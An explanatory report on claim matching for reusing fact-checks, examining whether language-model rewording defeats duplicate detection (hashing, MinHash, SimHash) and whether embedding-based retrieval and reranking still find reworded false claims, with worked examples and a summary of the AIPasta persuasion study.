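# Can AI Rewording Defeat the Matching of Already Debunked Claims?

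## What it means to reuse a fact-check

Fact-checking means testing public statements against evidence and publishing a verdict with the reasons for it. Claim matching is the narrower task of deciding whether an existing fact-check already answers a new statement and, if so, finding it. Newsrooms, platforms and messaging services want it because false claims keep coming back after being refuted. Language models can now reword one false claim in any number of ways at almost no cost, which raises the question of whether matching can still find the right fact-check.

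Fact-checking is a small profession, and most of its teams have too few staff to do the same work twice. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), a yearly count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, found 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, spread over 116 countries and 70 languages. Ten projects had started in 2025 and more than thirty had stopped. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and about three-quarters called their finances vulnerable or in crisis.

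### What a check costs, and why claims return

Sentence A, "Drinking hot lemon water cures the flu within two days", is an invented example. It resembles the claim that garlic water cures COVID-19, which *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) gives as an example of a claim that continues to circulate after being debunked.

Fact-checking claim A takes a lot of work. *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), a report by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact based on interviews with fact-checkers around the world, describes the usual process. The checker traces where the claim began, which Africa Check's office in Senegal called "50% of the work", and often tries to reach whoever made it. The checker then consults official and alternative sources and adds context for the reader. In most organisations, a senior editor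 also checks the draft for bias and weak evidence. The slow part is often waiting for other people. Rappler, a Philippine news site, needed months to get a list of the projects in a government building programme.

Shaar, Alam and colleagues estimate that checking a single nontrivial claim takes anywhere from a day or two to a week or two. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) puts it at hours or days. The difference probably reflects the kinds of claims being checked. One image search can expose a doctored photograph, while checking a claim about public spending may require a freedom-of-information request.

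A claim can keep spreading after a fact-check of it is published. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) points out that misleading claims spread through several channels at once, whatever rebuttals exist, and that they often start in one language and move into others by translation. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) notes that viral claims resurface after a quiet spell and that politicians repeat their favourite lines. Fact-checkers also meet the same claim in different words. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, both American fact-checkers, and found 749 claims that both had checked in slightly different wording.

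One finished check can answer many of these repeats. A social platform adds a label, with a link to the check, to each post it recognises as the same claim. A tipline, a number to which people forward suspicious messages, sends the check as a reply. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) describes a project by the technology nonprofit Meedan that compares tips from WhatsApp users with Indian fact-checks in five languages and can automatically send back a matching article. Search engines can show the check in their results when someone looks up the claim.

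Journalists also reuse fact-checks. After publishing one, Full Fact keeps monitoring newspapers, broadcasts and parliamentary reports, and asks those who repeat the refuted claim to correct it. In *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps*, McKeon, Larraz and colleagues describe ClaimCheck, a tool by the Spanish fact-checker Newtral and the broadcaster ABC Australia. Their prototype followed the tweets of every sitting politician in Spain and Australia and was designed to alert the newsroom through Teams or Slack when one of them repeated a checked claim. They noted at the outset that the software has trouble recognising a repeated claim when a politician rephrases it.

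*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that readers generally trust professional fact-checks more than those by volunteers, such as the Community Notes that users write on X, but that professionals are slower and cover less. Matching is appealing because it can apply an existing professional check to other posts that repeat the claim, although it cannot make the first check faster.

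### Matching and verification

A claim-matching system looks for an existing fact-check of a claim, while a verification system assesses whether the claim is true. To verify A, a system needs evidence about lemon, hot water and influenza. Arya and colleagues' verification system, RealTiCheck, uses a language model to search the web for news reports that bear on a recent claim, then judges whether they support it. To match A, a system needs an archive of fact-checks and some way of comparing sentences, but no information about influenza.

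Matching cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked. But the verdict comes from a named organisation that has shown its evidence and can correct the verdict if needed. This matters because fully automatic fact-checking has trouble earning trust, as Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues noted. The typical mistake of a matching system is to attach a sound verdict to the wrong post, while a verification system can reach the wrong verdict itself.

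### When two claims match

What counts as "the same claim" is less obvious than it looks, and Full Fact's 2021 definition is the most useful starting point. It takes a claim to be a statement about the world that is either true or false, which leaves out predictions, hypotheticals and personal beliefs. The truth conditions of a claim are what the world would have to be like for it to be true: "it is raining in London" is true if it is in fact raining in London. Two claims match when they have the same truth conditions, so that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. In symbols, with *t* for the truth conditions, *V* for the set of checked claims and *U* for the set of unchecked ones, the task is to find pairs where

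*t(v) = t(u)*, for some *v* in *V* and *u* in *U*.

Whether a fact-check can be reused does not depend on wording. Full Fact illustrates this with the sentence "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence with Emmanuel Macron's name in it. The two are nearly identical as text and close in meaning by most measures. But a fact-check of one cannot be reused for the other, because either man could have made the statement without the other making it.

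The lemon-water claim also shows the opposite case. B is A with the word "BREAKING" in front. C is "Two days of sipping warm water with lemon is enough to get rid of influenza". The table lists them with two other sentences that an inaccurate system might confuse with A.

| Sentence | How many of A's ten words it contains | Same truth conditions as A? |
|---|---|---|
| B: "BREAKING: Drinking hot lemon water cures the flu within two days" | 10 | Yes |
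| C: "Two days of sipping warm water with lemon is enough to get rid of influenza" | 4 | Yes, near enough |
| "Drinking hot lemon water eases the flu within two days" | 9 | No |
| "Many people drink hot lemon water when they have the flu" | 5 | No |

The last sentence is on the same topic as A and shares more words with A than C does, but it is very likely true. The third sentence differs from A by only one verb. However, a warm drink may well ease a sore throat without curing anything, so a verdict of "false" on A shouldn't be applied to the third sentence.

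Hot is not the same as warm, so if only the hot drink worked, one of A and C could be true and the other false. Full Fact treats claims as matching when their truth conditions are approximately equal, on the ground that all claims are somewhat ambiguous. It also offers a test that is easier to apply by hand, which is whether a reasonable person who came to believe either sentence would believe the other too. A and C pass this test, and any article that refutes A on medical grounds also refutes C.

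For some purposes Full Fact relaxes the definition so that it runs in only one direction. "Inflation is exactly 2.9%" can be true only if "inflation is about 3%" is also true, so a check that refutes the loose claim also refutes the precise one. Full Fact writes that the check could also confirm the precise claim, but this does not follow, because inflation of 3.1% would make the loose claim true and the precise one false. The error matters little for debunking, which depends on refutation. The direction still matters, because a check that refutes "hot lemon water cures the flu" also refutes A, which only adds a deadline, while a check that refutes only A leaves open whether the drink works in a week.

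### ClaimReview, the shared format

A matching system can only find what is in its archive, and the small overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact suggests that any single organisation's archive misses most of the others' fact-checks. Pooling the archives requires a common format. Since 2015 that format has been ClaimReview, a short block of code that a fact-checker adds to an article so that software can read it. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, it records details such as the statement, the speaker, the date and the rating. ClaimReview is part of Schema.org, an open set of standards that websites also use to mark up recipes and films.

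The number of fact-checks available for reuse depends on who collects them and how. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, collected about 398,000 reviews published between January 2016 and March 2026 by 848 publishers, and kept some 335,000 after dropping publishers that did not meet their standard for credible fact-checkers. The Duke lab's own public database, Fact-Check Insights, is smaller. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, counted 260,863 entries from 1,007 organisations, with only 7% in English and Filipino the most common language. However, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, drew 214,646 claims from the ClaimReview database that the same lab maintains and found 31.6% in English. That is over 60,000 English claims, compared with about 18,000 in Yi's count. Differences in sampling do not easily explain so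 large a gap, so judging how well the archive covers a given language would require a new count.

The entries are also untidy. Rothermel and colleagues found that the claim field often contains only half a sentence, reveals the verdict, or opens with padding such as "Social media posts claiming...". Only 13.3% of entries gave the address where the claim had appeared. Yi counted 24,869 different rating labels. The stored version of A might therefore read "Posts say lemon water is a flu cure", with a rating used by only one website. A matching system has to handle such entries even when nobody has deliberately reworded the claim. Only about 0.3% of the reviews that Rothermel and colleagues gathered concerned claims that held up, so a match almost always means that the fact-checked claim did not.

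In June 2025 Google began to remove the special display of ClaimReview verdicts from its search results. Poynter (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson had described this to the International Fact-Checking Network as a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) cited regulatory filings, according to which users in the European Union saw fact-checks over 120 million times in six months of 2024. Both claims can be true, because a very small share of Google's results is still a very large number of views.

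The loss affects matching less than it might seem. The format is open, the code remains in the articles, and Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still documents a way for developers to query the collection behind Fact Check Explorer, the company's search page for fact-checks. Output of tagged articles had begun to dip before Google's change. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024.

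### How to score a matching system

Researchers use several measures to judge these systems. Plain accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive in a day and 20 of them repeat a claim that someone has already checked. A system that never declared a match would be right about 980 posts, but it would miss all 20 of the posts it was built to find.

Suppose instead that the system scores each post for its similarity to the closest fact-check and declares a match whenever the score passes a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, it declares 16 matches, and 12 of them are right. Precision, the share of declared matches that are right, is 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall, the share of true matches that the system finds, is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. If the threshold is lowered to 0.70, the system declares 40 matches, of which 18 are right, so recall rises to 0.90 and precision falls to 0.45.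 The better setting depends on the use. A journalist can discard a bad suggestion in seconds, but a tipline that replies automatically sends the wrong article to a member of the public.

Other systems declare nothing and simply return a ranked list of candidate fact-checks. Take four of the twenty repeats, and say the right fact-check comes first for two of them, fourth for another, and nowhere in the top five for the last. Success@k is the share of posts for which a right fact-check appears among the first *k* results, so success@5 is 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and success@1 is 0.50. MAP@k, short for mean average precision, also rewards a high position. Where each post has a single right fact-check, the post earns one divided by the rank, and nothing if the check falls outside the first *k*. Here the posts earn 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, and the mean gives a MAP@5 of 0.56. (Where a post has several right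 fact-checks, the score averages the precision at each rank where one of them appears.)

Ranking scores need careful interpretation because they usually measure performance on claims that already have a matching fact-check. Full Fact describes an early test from CheckThat!, a recurring research competition, with 1,197 tweets and 10,375 Snopes articles. The organisers took the tweets from the articles, so almost every tweet had a matching fact-check. In its own monitoring, Full Fact may compare 40 to 80 recent checks with up to 100,000 sentences from the media on a given day, and it expects only a few matches. A system that does very well on the CheckThat! test can still produce more false alarms than a newsroom can handle in this kind of monitoring.

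The three lemon-water sentences show why matching is difficult. An exact hash, a short code computed from a text, changes completely when "BREAKING" is added, so it fails to match even B to A. Counting shared words matches B easily, but it ranks the harmless sentence about what people drink above C. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning, should place C close to A, but they may place "eases the flu" just as close. Which systems can recognise that C repeats A without also matching sentences that do not?

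## The case that AI rewording defeats duplicate detection

Systems that compare wording cannot recognise C as a repeat of A. Propaganda researchers foresaw this problem before language models were widely used, because they had caught many campaigns by their repeated wording. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, more than 21 million of them, or 96%, were recognisable as the output of search-and-replace techniques, which swap words in and out of a template.

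In *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (2020), Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that researchers regularly saw "repetitive phrasing" in disinformation operations, and that advances in AI-generated content "will eliminate those tells". Repetition helps researchers because copied text is easy to search for. Her main example was "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence, who placed articles with CounterPunch and other left-leaning websites. When a reporter told CounterPunch's editors about an FBI report on Donovan, they went through her work and found that some of it matched articles by another journalist, who turned out to be invented too.

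*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument in more detail. DiResta was a co-author, so the two statements are not independent. An operation faking public opinion needs many speakers. Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives used networks of automated accounts, but writing different text for each account was hard, so the accounts posted copied text and investigators could often spot them. Twitter changed its trending algorithm to reduce the effect of bots, and some well-funded state operations moved to more carefully built fake personas. A language model can write large amounts of varied text, so Goldstein and colleagues listed "Propaganda is less discoverable" among the technology's likely effects. They did not expect campaigns to become undetectable, because they thought detection systems would turn to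 other signals.

They also worked out when using a model would pay. Let *w* be an operator's hourly wage, *L_h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L_r* the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, and *p* the share of those posts that are usable. A human-written post costs *w/L_h*. If running the model costs next to nothing, a usable machine-written post costs *w/(p·L_r)*, which is the time spent reading it and the rejects that came with it. The model is cheaper when

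*L_r / L_h > 1/p*.

If one output in five is usable, the model saves time as long as a person can read five posts faster than they can write one. Rewording should yield usable text more often than writing from scratch, because the operator supplies the message and the model only has to restate it. With current models, the usable share *p* is probably close to 1 for a task this simple.

More recent papers make the same point about newer technology. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI-controlled accounts to vary their tone and content and so evade detectors that caught "copy-paste" bots. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, writes that messages with the same meaning but different wording weaken "detection based on exact duplication", which is a narrower claim than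 that they defeat detection in general. Both papers are forecasts or frameworks, and neither tests a detector. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

These sources all discuss how to discover a campaign. Their argument also applies to fact-checks, because once a person attaches a fact-check to one post, a platform can use duplicate detection to find the copies and label them too. A single human decision then covers 1,000 accounts that post the same text, but the platform may need 1,000 decisions if each account posts a different rewording and the software compares only words. How likely that is depends on how the software compares texts.

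### Exact hashes and shared word sequences

The simplest method, exact hashing, already fails on B. A function such as MD5 gives identical texts the same code, so software can quickly look up a new post in a table of known codes instead of comparing it with every stored post. Converting the text to lower case and deleting punctuation first would help match posts that differ only in capitalization or punctuation, but it would not help with B, which has an extra word.

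Near-duplicate detection tolerates small changes. It starts by cutting each text into overlapping sequences, called shingles. The ten words of A give eight three-word shingles: "drinking hot lemon", "hot lemon water", "lemon water cures" and so on, up to "within two days". B has the same eight and one more, "breaking drinking hot". The Jaccard index, *J*, is the number of shingles that two texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

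*J(A, B) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89*.

C has fifteen words and therefore thirteen shingles. It begins with "two days", the words that end A, but the two sentences share no run of three words, so *J(A, C)* = 0/21 = 0.

Short texts lose their resemblance quickly, because changing one word can destroy three shingles. "Drinking hot lemony water cures a flu within 2 days" differs from A only in the third, sixth and ninth of its ten words, yet it shares none of A's three-word shingles. A person could make these changes without a language model. Character shingles are less affected by such small edits. With sequences of five characters, including spaces, the "lemony" sentence has a *J* of about 0.49 with A. C still reaches only 0.10, from the sequences it shares with A in "lemon", "water", "two days" and the first letters of "within".

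*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data mining textbook, states that the Jaccard index applied to documents captures "character-level similarity" and that similarity of meaning calls for other techniques. Its examples of good uses are detecting plagiarism, mirror copies of websites, and newspaper articles that reprint the same agency story with small changes. In each of these, large stretches of the original text survive.

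### MinHash and banding

Computing *J* for every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on very large datasets, calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, comparing them all would take five days, and ten million documents would take more than a year.

MinHash reduces the work by estimating *J* from a small summary of each text. In principle, it shuffles all the shingles in the collection into a random order and records which of each text's shingles comes first. Real systems use hash functions to imitate the shuffling. A and B have nine distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to come first among the nine. If one of the eight shared shingles comes first, both texts get the same entry. If "breaking drinking hot" does, they get different entries. The chance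 of agreement is therefore 8/9, which is *J*. With 100 different shuffles, each text gets a signature of 100 entries, and the share of entries on which two signatures agree is an estimate of *J*. A and B would agree on about 89 entries, and A and C on none. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, Broder put the summaries at a few hundred bytes per document for a collection of hundreds of millions, and he too described what they measure as "syntactic similarity".

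Comparing all pairs of signatures would still be slow, so a further step, banding, picks out the pairs worth comparing. The software divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* entries and looks for texts that agree on every entry of at least one band. Two texts agree on a whole band with probability *J^r*. They fail to agree on that band with probability *1 − J^r*, and on all the bands with probability *(1 − J^r)^b*. The chance that the software picks out the pair is therefore

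*P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b*.

Leskovec uses 20 bands of 5 entries. For A and B, the chance that a given band matches, *J^5*, is about 0.55, and the chance that none of the 20 match is roughly one in ten million. The table gives the result for each lemon-water sentence.

| Sentence compared with A | Shared / distinct shingles | *J* | Chance of being picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, with "BREAKING" in front | 8 / 9 | 0.89 | Almost 1 |
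| "…eases the flu within two days" | 5 / 11 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| "Many people drink hot lemon water…" | 1 / 16 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| C, the rewording | 0 / 21 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks last, below two sentences that do not make A's claim. The "eases" sentence has about a one-in-three chance of becoming a candidate, although a later check of its actual *J* against a threshold such as 0.8 would remove it.

Different settings would not let the software find C. With 100 bands of one entry each, it would pick out almost any pair that shared a few shingles, including, with probability 0.998, the harmless sentence about what people drink. But *J* is 0 for C, so the formula gives 0 for every choice of *b* and *r*. This part of the argument about rewording follows from the method itself, which counts shared sequences and so cannot find a text that shares none.

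### SimHash and images

SimHash, another way of making a short code, assigns each word a fixed, random-looking string of, for example, 64 zeros and ones. For each of the 64 positions, it adds one for every word in the text that has a 1 there and subtracts one for every word that has a 0. It then writes a 1 if the total is positive and a 0 if not, and the resulting 64 digits are the text's fingerprint. Texts that share most of their words have fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, by Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, showed that the technique suits a collection of several billion web pages. For eight billion pages, a 64-bit fingerprint works well, with pages counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most three bits.

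Social media posts are much shorter than web pages, so each word affects more of the 64 bits. If every word counts equally, the extra word in B changes about eight of A's bits on average, so a limit of three would usually miss even B. A looser limit would catch B, but the "eases" sentence also differs from A by about eight bits, so no limit can reliably separate the two. C differs from A by about 26 bits, close to the 32 expected for two unrelated texts.

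Platforms can match pictures with a separate technique, perceptual hashing, which computes a code from an image's visual pattern, such as which areas are light and which are dark. A resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code. Because the code doesn't depend on the surrounding text, a platform that has stored the code of a doctored photograph can recognise the photograph however often a language model rewrites the caption, although a new caption may make a new claim about it.

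### The AIPasta study

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, produced reworded propaganda, which they call AIPasta by analogy with copypasta, and tested its effect on readers. They started with about 690,000 Twitter posts from 2020 with the hashtags #StopTheSteal or #Plandemic. The first hashtag promoted the false claim that the US presidential election had been stolen, and the second promoted the false claim that a secret elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. They extracted the copypasta from these posts and had GPT-3.5 reword each message ten times. The prompt told the model to keep the meaning and approximate length, reorder the parts, and reuse as few words as possible. It also told the model to leave hashtags unchanged, so anyone searching by hashtag would still find the reworded messages.

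They measured the change in two ways. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose by 44% on average. Semantic similarity, which they computed from embeddings, fell by roughly 7%. We can't tell directly from either figure what a duplicate detector would do, but we can work it out for an example printed in the paper. The original post falsely asserts that a vaccine is more dangerous than the virus, and lists alarming reactions. Using three-word shingles, its *J* with the three printed rewordings is 0.02, 0.12 and 0.10. With 20 bands of 5, even the closest rewording has only about a 1 in 1,850 chance of being picked out.

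The three rewordings resemble one another (*J* between 0.19 and 0.24) more than they resemble the original, partly because GPT-3.5 turned the list of medical terms into "blood clots, strokes, heart attacks" every time. Banding would still find the closest pair of rewordings less than 2% of the time. Three examples are very few, but they suggest that a model can leave repetitive phrasing of its own, so DiResta's "eliminate" may have been too strong.

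The experiment was about persuasion. In mid-2024 the researchers recruited 1,200 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and divided them into three groups. One group saw copypasta, another saw AIPasta, and a control group saw other posts. For the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on the page repeated the campaign's message. Each participant did this for both campaigns and answered questions after each.

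AIPasta raised people's estimates of how many others agreed with the campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Copypasta raised them by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two was about half a point, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewording or copying is better at creating an impression of consensus.

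Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the claims across all participants. This surprised the researchers because many earlier studies had found that people rate repeated statements as truer. They suggest that belief was too low to begin with, at 2.5 to 2.9 on a six-point scale, and that their design lacked the mix of new and repeated statements that usually brings out the effect. In an unplanned analysis, AIPasta increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). Participants recognised both kinds of post as attempts to persuade them, on average rating copypasta 5.1 out of 6 and AIPasta 5.2.

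People who had seen copypasta were less willing than the control group to share such a post, while those who had seen AIPasta showed no significant drop. The direct comparison between copypasta and AIPasta was again not significant (*p* = 0.075). When asked what they remembered, some participants in the copypasta group said only that the messages had been copied and pasted. Verbatim repetition is evidently a warning sign for readers as well as for software, and rewording removes it. Dash and colleagues also cite earlier psychological research in which false information was harder to correct when people had encountered it in varied wording than when they had encountered it word for word. If that holds on social media, a reworded claim would be harder to debunk even if the platform found the right fact-check.

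### Detecting AI authorship is a different task

Dash and colleagues then tried five detectors of AI-written text on the #StopTheSteal posts. RoBERTa-MPU labelled nearly everything human, so it was right on 99% of the copypasta but only 5% of the AIPasta. MAGE did best on the AIPasta, at 62%, but classed only half of the copypasta correctly. Averaged over the two kinds of post, the five detectors scored between 51% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. AI-written text usually has low perplexity, but the scores for AIPasta and copypasta overlapped almost completely.

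Detecting that a machine wrote a post is a different task from identifying the claim it makes, so these results don't show that posts can no longer be matched to fact-checks. The fact-check of A would apply to C even if a person had written C. A near-duplicate search would find B at once even if a language model had written it. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not connect a post with a fact-check, and it would flag every harmless message that someone had polished with a chatbot.

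By the two similarity measures, the wording changed a great deal but the meaning only a little, and this gap matters for matching. X, formerly Twitter, had announced that it would suppress low-quality posts with "similar or duplicate content", and Dash and colleagues predict that detection of this kind may miss AIPasta. They did not run such a system, but the low Jaccard scores in their own example support the prediction if the system compares words. Their own method for finding the original copypasta compared posts' embeddings instead of their words. They linked posts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 and looked for clusters. In *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*, Dhamani and Engler expect basic keyword tools to fall short against AI-generated text, but they also note that the abilities that make language models good at producing such text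 make them good at classifying it.

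## The case that matching by meaning still finds reworded claims

An operator who rewords the lemon-water claim to spread it still needs readers of C to believe that lemon water gets rid of the flu in two days. The operator can change almost every word but has to keep the meaning, so a system that compares meanings should still connect C with the fact-check of A.

Many people who build matching tools think that matching by meaning still finds reworded claims. Meedan turned to embeddings to match claims like "climate change has never happened so fast" with a claim that the Earth is heating up faster than ever. Full Fact writes that its tools "consistently find repeats of a claim even if different words are used". Larraz, Míguez and Sallicati (2023) describe the experiments behind Newtral's ClaimCheck in *Semantic similarity models for automated fact-checking* and call such models "a valuable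 tool for detecting paraphrases".

In *Unmasking information manipulation*, Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to propaganda. They work for VIGINUM, the French government service that looks for foreign interference online. They doubt that anyone can reliably tell whether a single message came from a machine, so they search for groups of messages that say similar things in different words. They write that this "shows great promise" for finding text generated by AI on a large scale.

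These builders are describing their own tools, so their praise deserves some skepticism. But they also report failures, which occur at particular steps of the process.

### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a sentence into a fixed number of values, usually several hundred. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which VIGINUM chose, produces 512. No single value has a readable meaning, but together they define a direction in a space with 512 dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings should have nearly the same direction.

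Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*.

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists value by value and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

In an invented example, a model uses only two values per sentence and gives A the pair (3, 4) and C the pair (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the harmless sentence about what people drink when they have the flu gets (5, 0), its similarity to A is 15/25 = 0.60. C therefore ranks above the harmless sentence, which word counting could not achieve.

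In the documentation for *D3lta*, the software that implements VIGINUM's method, "Les chats sont gris" has a similarity score of 0.956 with "Cats are grey", although the two have no word in common. However, it scores 0.809 against its negation, "Les chats ne sont pas gris", and only 0.746 against an English version that ends in "aren't they?". A threshold low enough to accept the English question would also accept the denial, and the software puts all four sentences in one cluster. Grouping them together does little harm when an analyst is looking for accounts that work together, but a fact-checking system that made the same mistake would attach a "false" verdict to a post denying the false claim.

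### Contrastive training

Embedding models learn which directions to assign from pairs of texts. KInIT's *Fact-Check Retrieval Using Text Embedding Models*, by a Slovak research institute, explains this with a model called E5. Its developers collected pairs of related texts, such as Reddit posts with their comments, questions with upvoted answers, and Wikipedia headings with the passages below them. Training makes the embeddings of each pair more similar and pushes apart the embeddings of texts that do not belong together. This is contrastive training, and a common formula for the error that it reduces is

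*L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]*.

Here *s⁺* is the similarity of the matching pair, each *s⁻* is the similarity of a non-matching pair, and *τ* is a small constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the error. If *τ* = 0.1 and an untrained model gives A and C a similarity of 0.6, but A and a sentence about growing lemons 0.7, the error is 1.31. If training moves the two similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the error drops to 0.02. After millions of such adjustments, "flu" and "influenza" affect a sentence's direction in much the same way.

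The choice of training pairs strongly affects what a model learns. A Reddit comment is paired with its post even though it may contradict the post. A model trained on such pairs learns to recognize texts about the same thing, which is a weaker relation than being true under the same conditions. This probably helps explain why a sentence and its negation can get such similar embeddings. Developers can correct for this by adding difficult non-matches to the training data, such as A paired with "Drinking hot lemon water eases the flu within two days".

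Training can also enable a model to match claims across languages. Meedan started with Sentence-BERT, an English embedding model that already performed well, and trained a second model to give English sentences nearly the same embeddings as Sentence-BERT did, and to give their translations similar embeddings. The resulting model could match a Hindi or Tamil version of C to an English fact-check of A, although Meedan tested it mainly on pairs in the same language.

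### From a large archive to a short list

A retriever computes embeddings for all the fact-checks in advance. When C arrives, the retriever computes one new embedding and looks for the stored ones closest to it. ClaimCheck searches about 300,000 fact-checks in more than 20 languages. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) reports that its tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Checking each of those sentences against every fact-check in an archive the size of ClaimCheck's would take about 100 billion comparisons a day.

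Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these comparisons. One common method links each stored embedding to some of its neighbours, forming a network with several layers. The search for C starts in a sparse top layer, where the links cover long distances, and keeps moving to whichever linked embedding is closest to C. When no link leads closer, the search drops to a denser layer and continues. It examines only a small part of the archive, so it occasionally misses the closest fact-check.

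The short list then goes to a reranker. The retriever compresses each sentence into an embedding separately, while a reranker processes both sentences together and can match "cures" in one to "eases" in the other. Reranking is too slow for a whole archive but practical for a few dozen or a few hundred candidates. In *CAISA at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), an entry in a research competition, two embedding models selected 500 candidate claims and a language model, LLaMA, then judged their relevance.

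The table shows what the two steps would ideally do with the lemon-water sentences. All the scores are invented. The reranker's score is its estimated probability of a match.

| Sentence compared with A | Retriever's cosine similarity | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|
| B, with "BREAKING" in front | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "…eases the flu within two days" | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| C, the rewording | 0.96 | 0.94 |
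| "Many people drink hot lemon water…" | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The retriever only has to put the right fact-check on the short list. If it fails, the reranker never receives the pair and cannot correct the mistake.

Larraz and colleagues compared three designs: keyword search followed by a classifier, embedding search with a similarity threshold, and embedding search followed by a classifier. The last worked best. Adding the classifier raised MAP@1 from 0.75 to 0.82, but the share of similar claims found in the top ten fell from 0.78 to 0.71 because the classifier rejected some true matches. Search slowed as the archive grew, so they preferred a lighter model unless a heavier one improved results by more than 3%.

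Their classifiers fell well short of the table's ideal on PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. In the Spanish version, 44% of the pairs were true matches. Newtral's chosen model found 99.9% of them, but only 45% of the pairs it accepted were true matches, which means that it accepted almost every pair. It would probably have accepted "eases" as well. These were small models tested in 2022, and a current large language model should do much better.

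Full Fact had similar trouble with plain embeddings, which "often confused different people or places" and so might match its sentences about Johnson and Macron. To fix this, it added other evidence. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) describes a small neural network that estimates the probability of a match from the embeddings, the people and places named in each sentence, and a BM25 score. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

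Full Fact's supporters labelled thousands of possible pairs to retrain this system. In *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI*, Full Fact describes a match that the old version missed and the retrained one found. The claim mentioned "either side of a vehicle", and the newspaper wrote "both on the right and the left". A search for specific words would miss this kind of rewording, though one case cannot establish how often the system succeeds.

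Labels also determine what a system treats as the same meaning. When three of Newtral's annotators first sorted 100 pairs into similar, related and dissimilar, they disagreed on half of them. After they discussed the criteria, disagreement fell to 30%, and the team then dropped the "related" category. Its final rules count two statements as similar even if their figures conflict. In one such pair, one statement reports more than 4,100 arrests for gender-based violence since the start of a lockdown, and the other reports nearly 9,000 during the state of emergency. These claims do not match under Full Fact's definition, because one could be true and the other false. Newtral's rule helps journalists find relevant earlier work, but it is too loose for attaching verdicts automatically.

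### Rewriting the post before the search

Many posts are much messier than C. A more realistic version might be: "My nan swears by this!! Two days sipping warm water with lemon and her flu was GONE. Why won't doctors tell you??" The grandmother and the question about doctors both affect the embedding, although neither is part of the claim about lemon water.

Claim normalization removes extraneous material from a post by rewriting it as one plain statement before the search. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes a competition in which 18 teams attempted this across 20 languages. Most teams used language models. The team that came first in 13 of the languages had several models rewrite each post, then kept the rewrite whose embedding was closest to the average.

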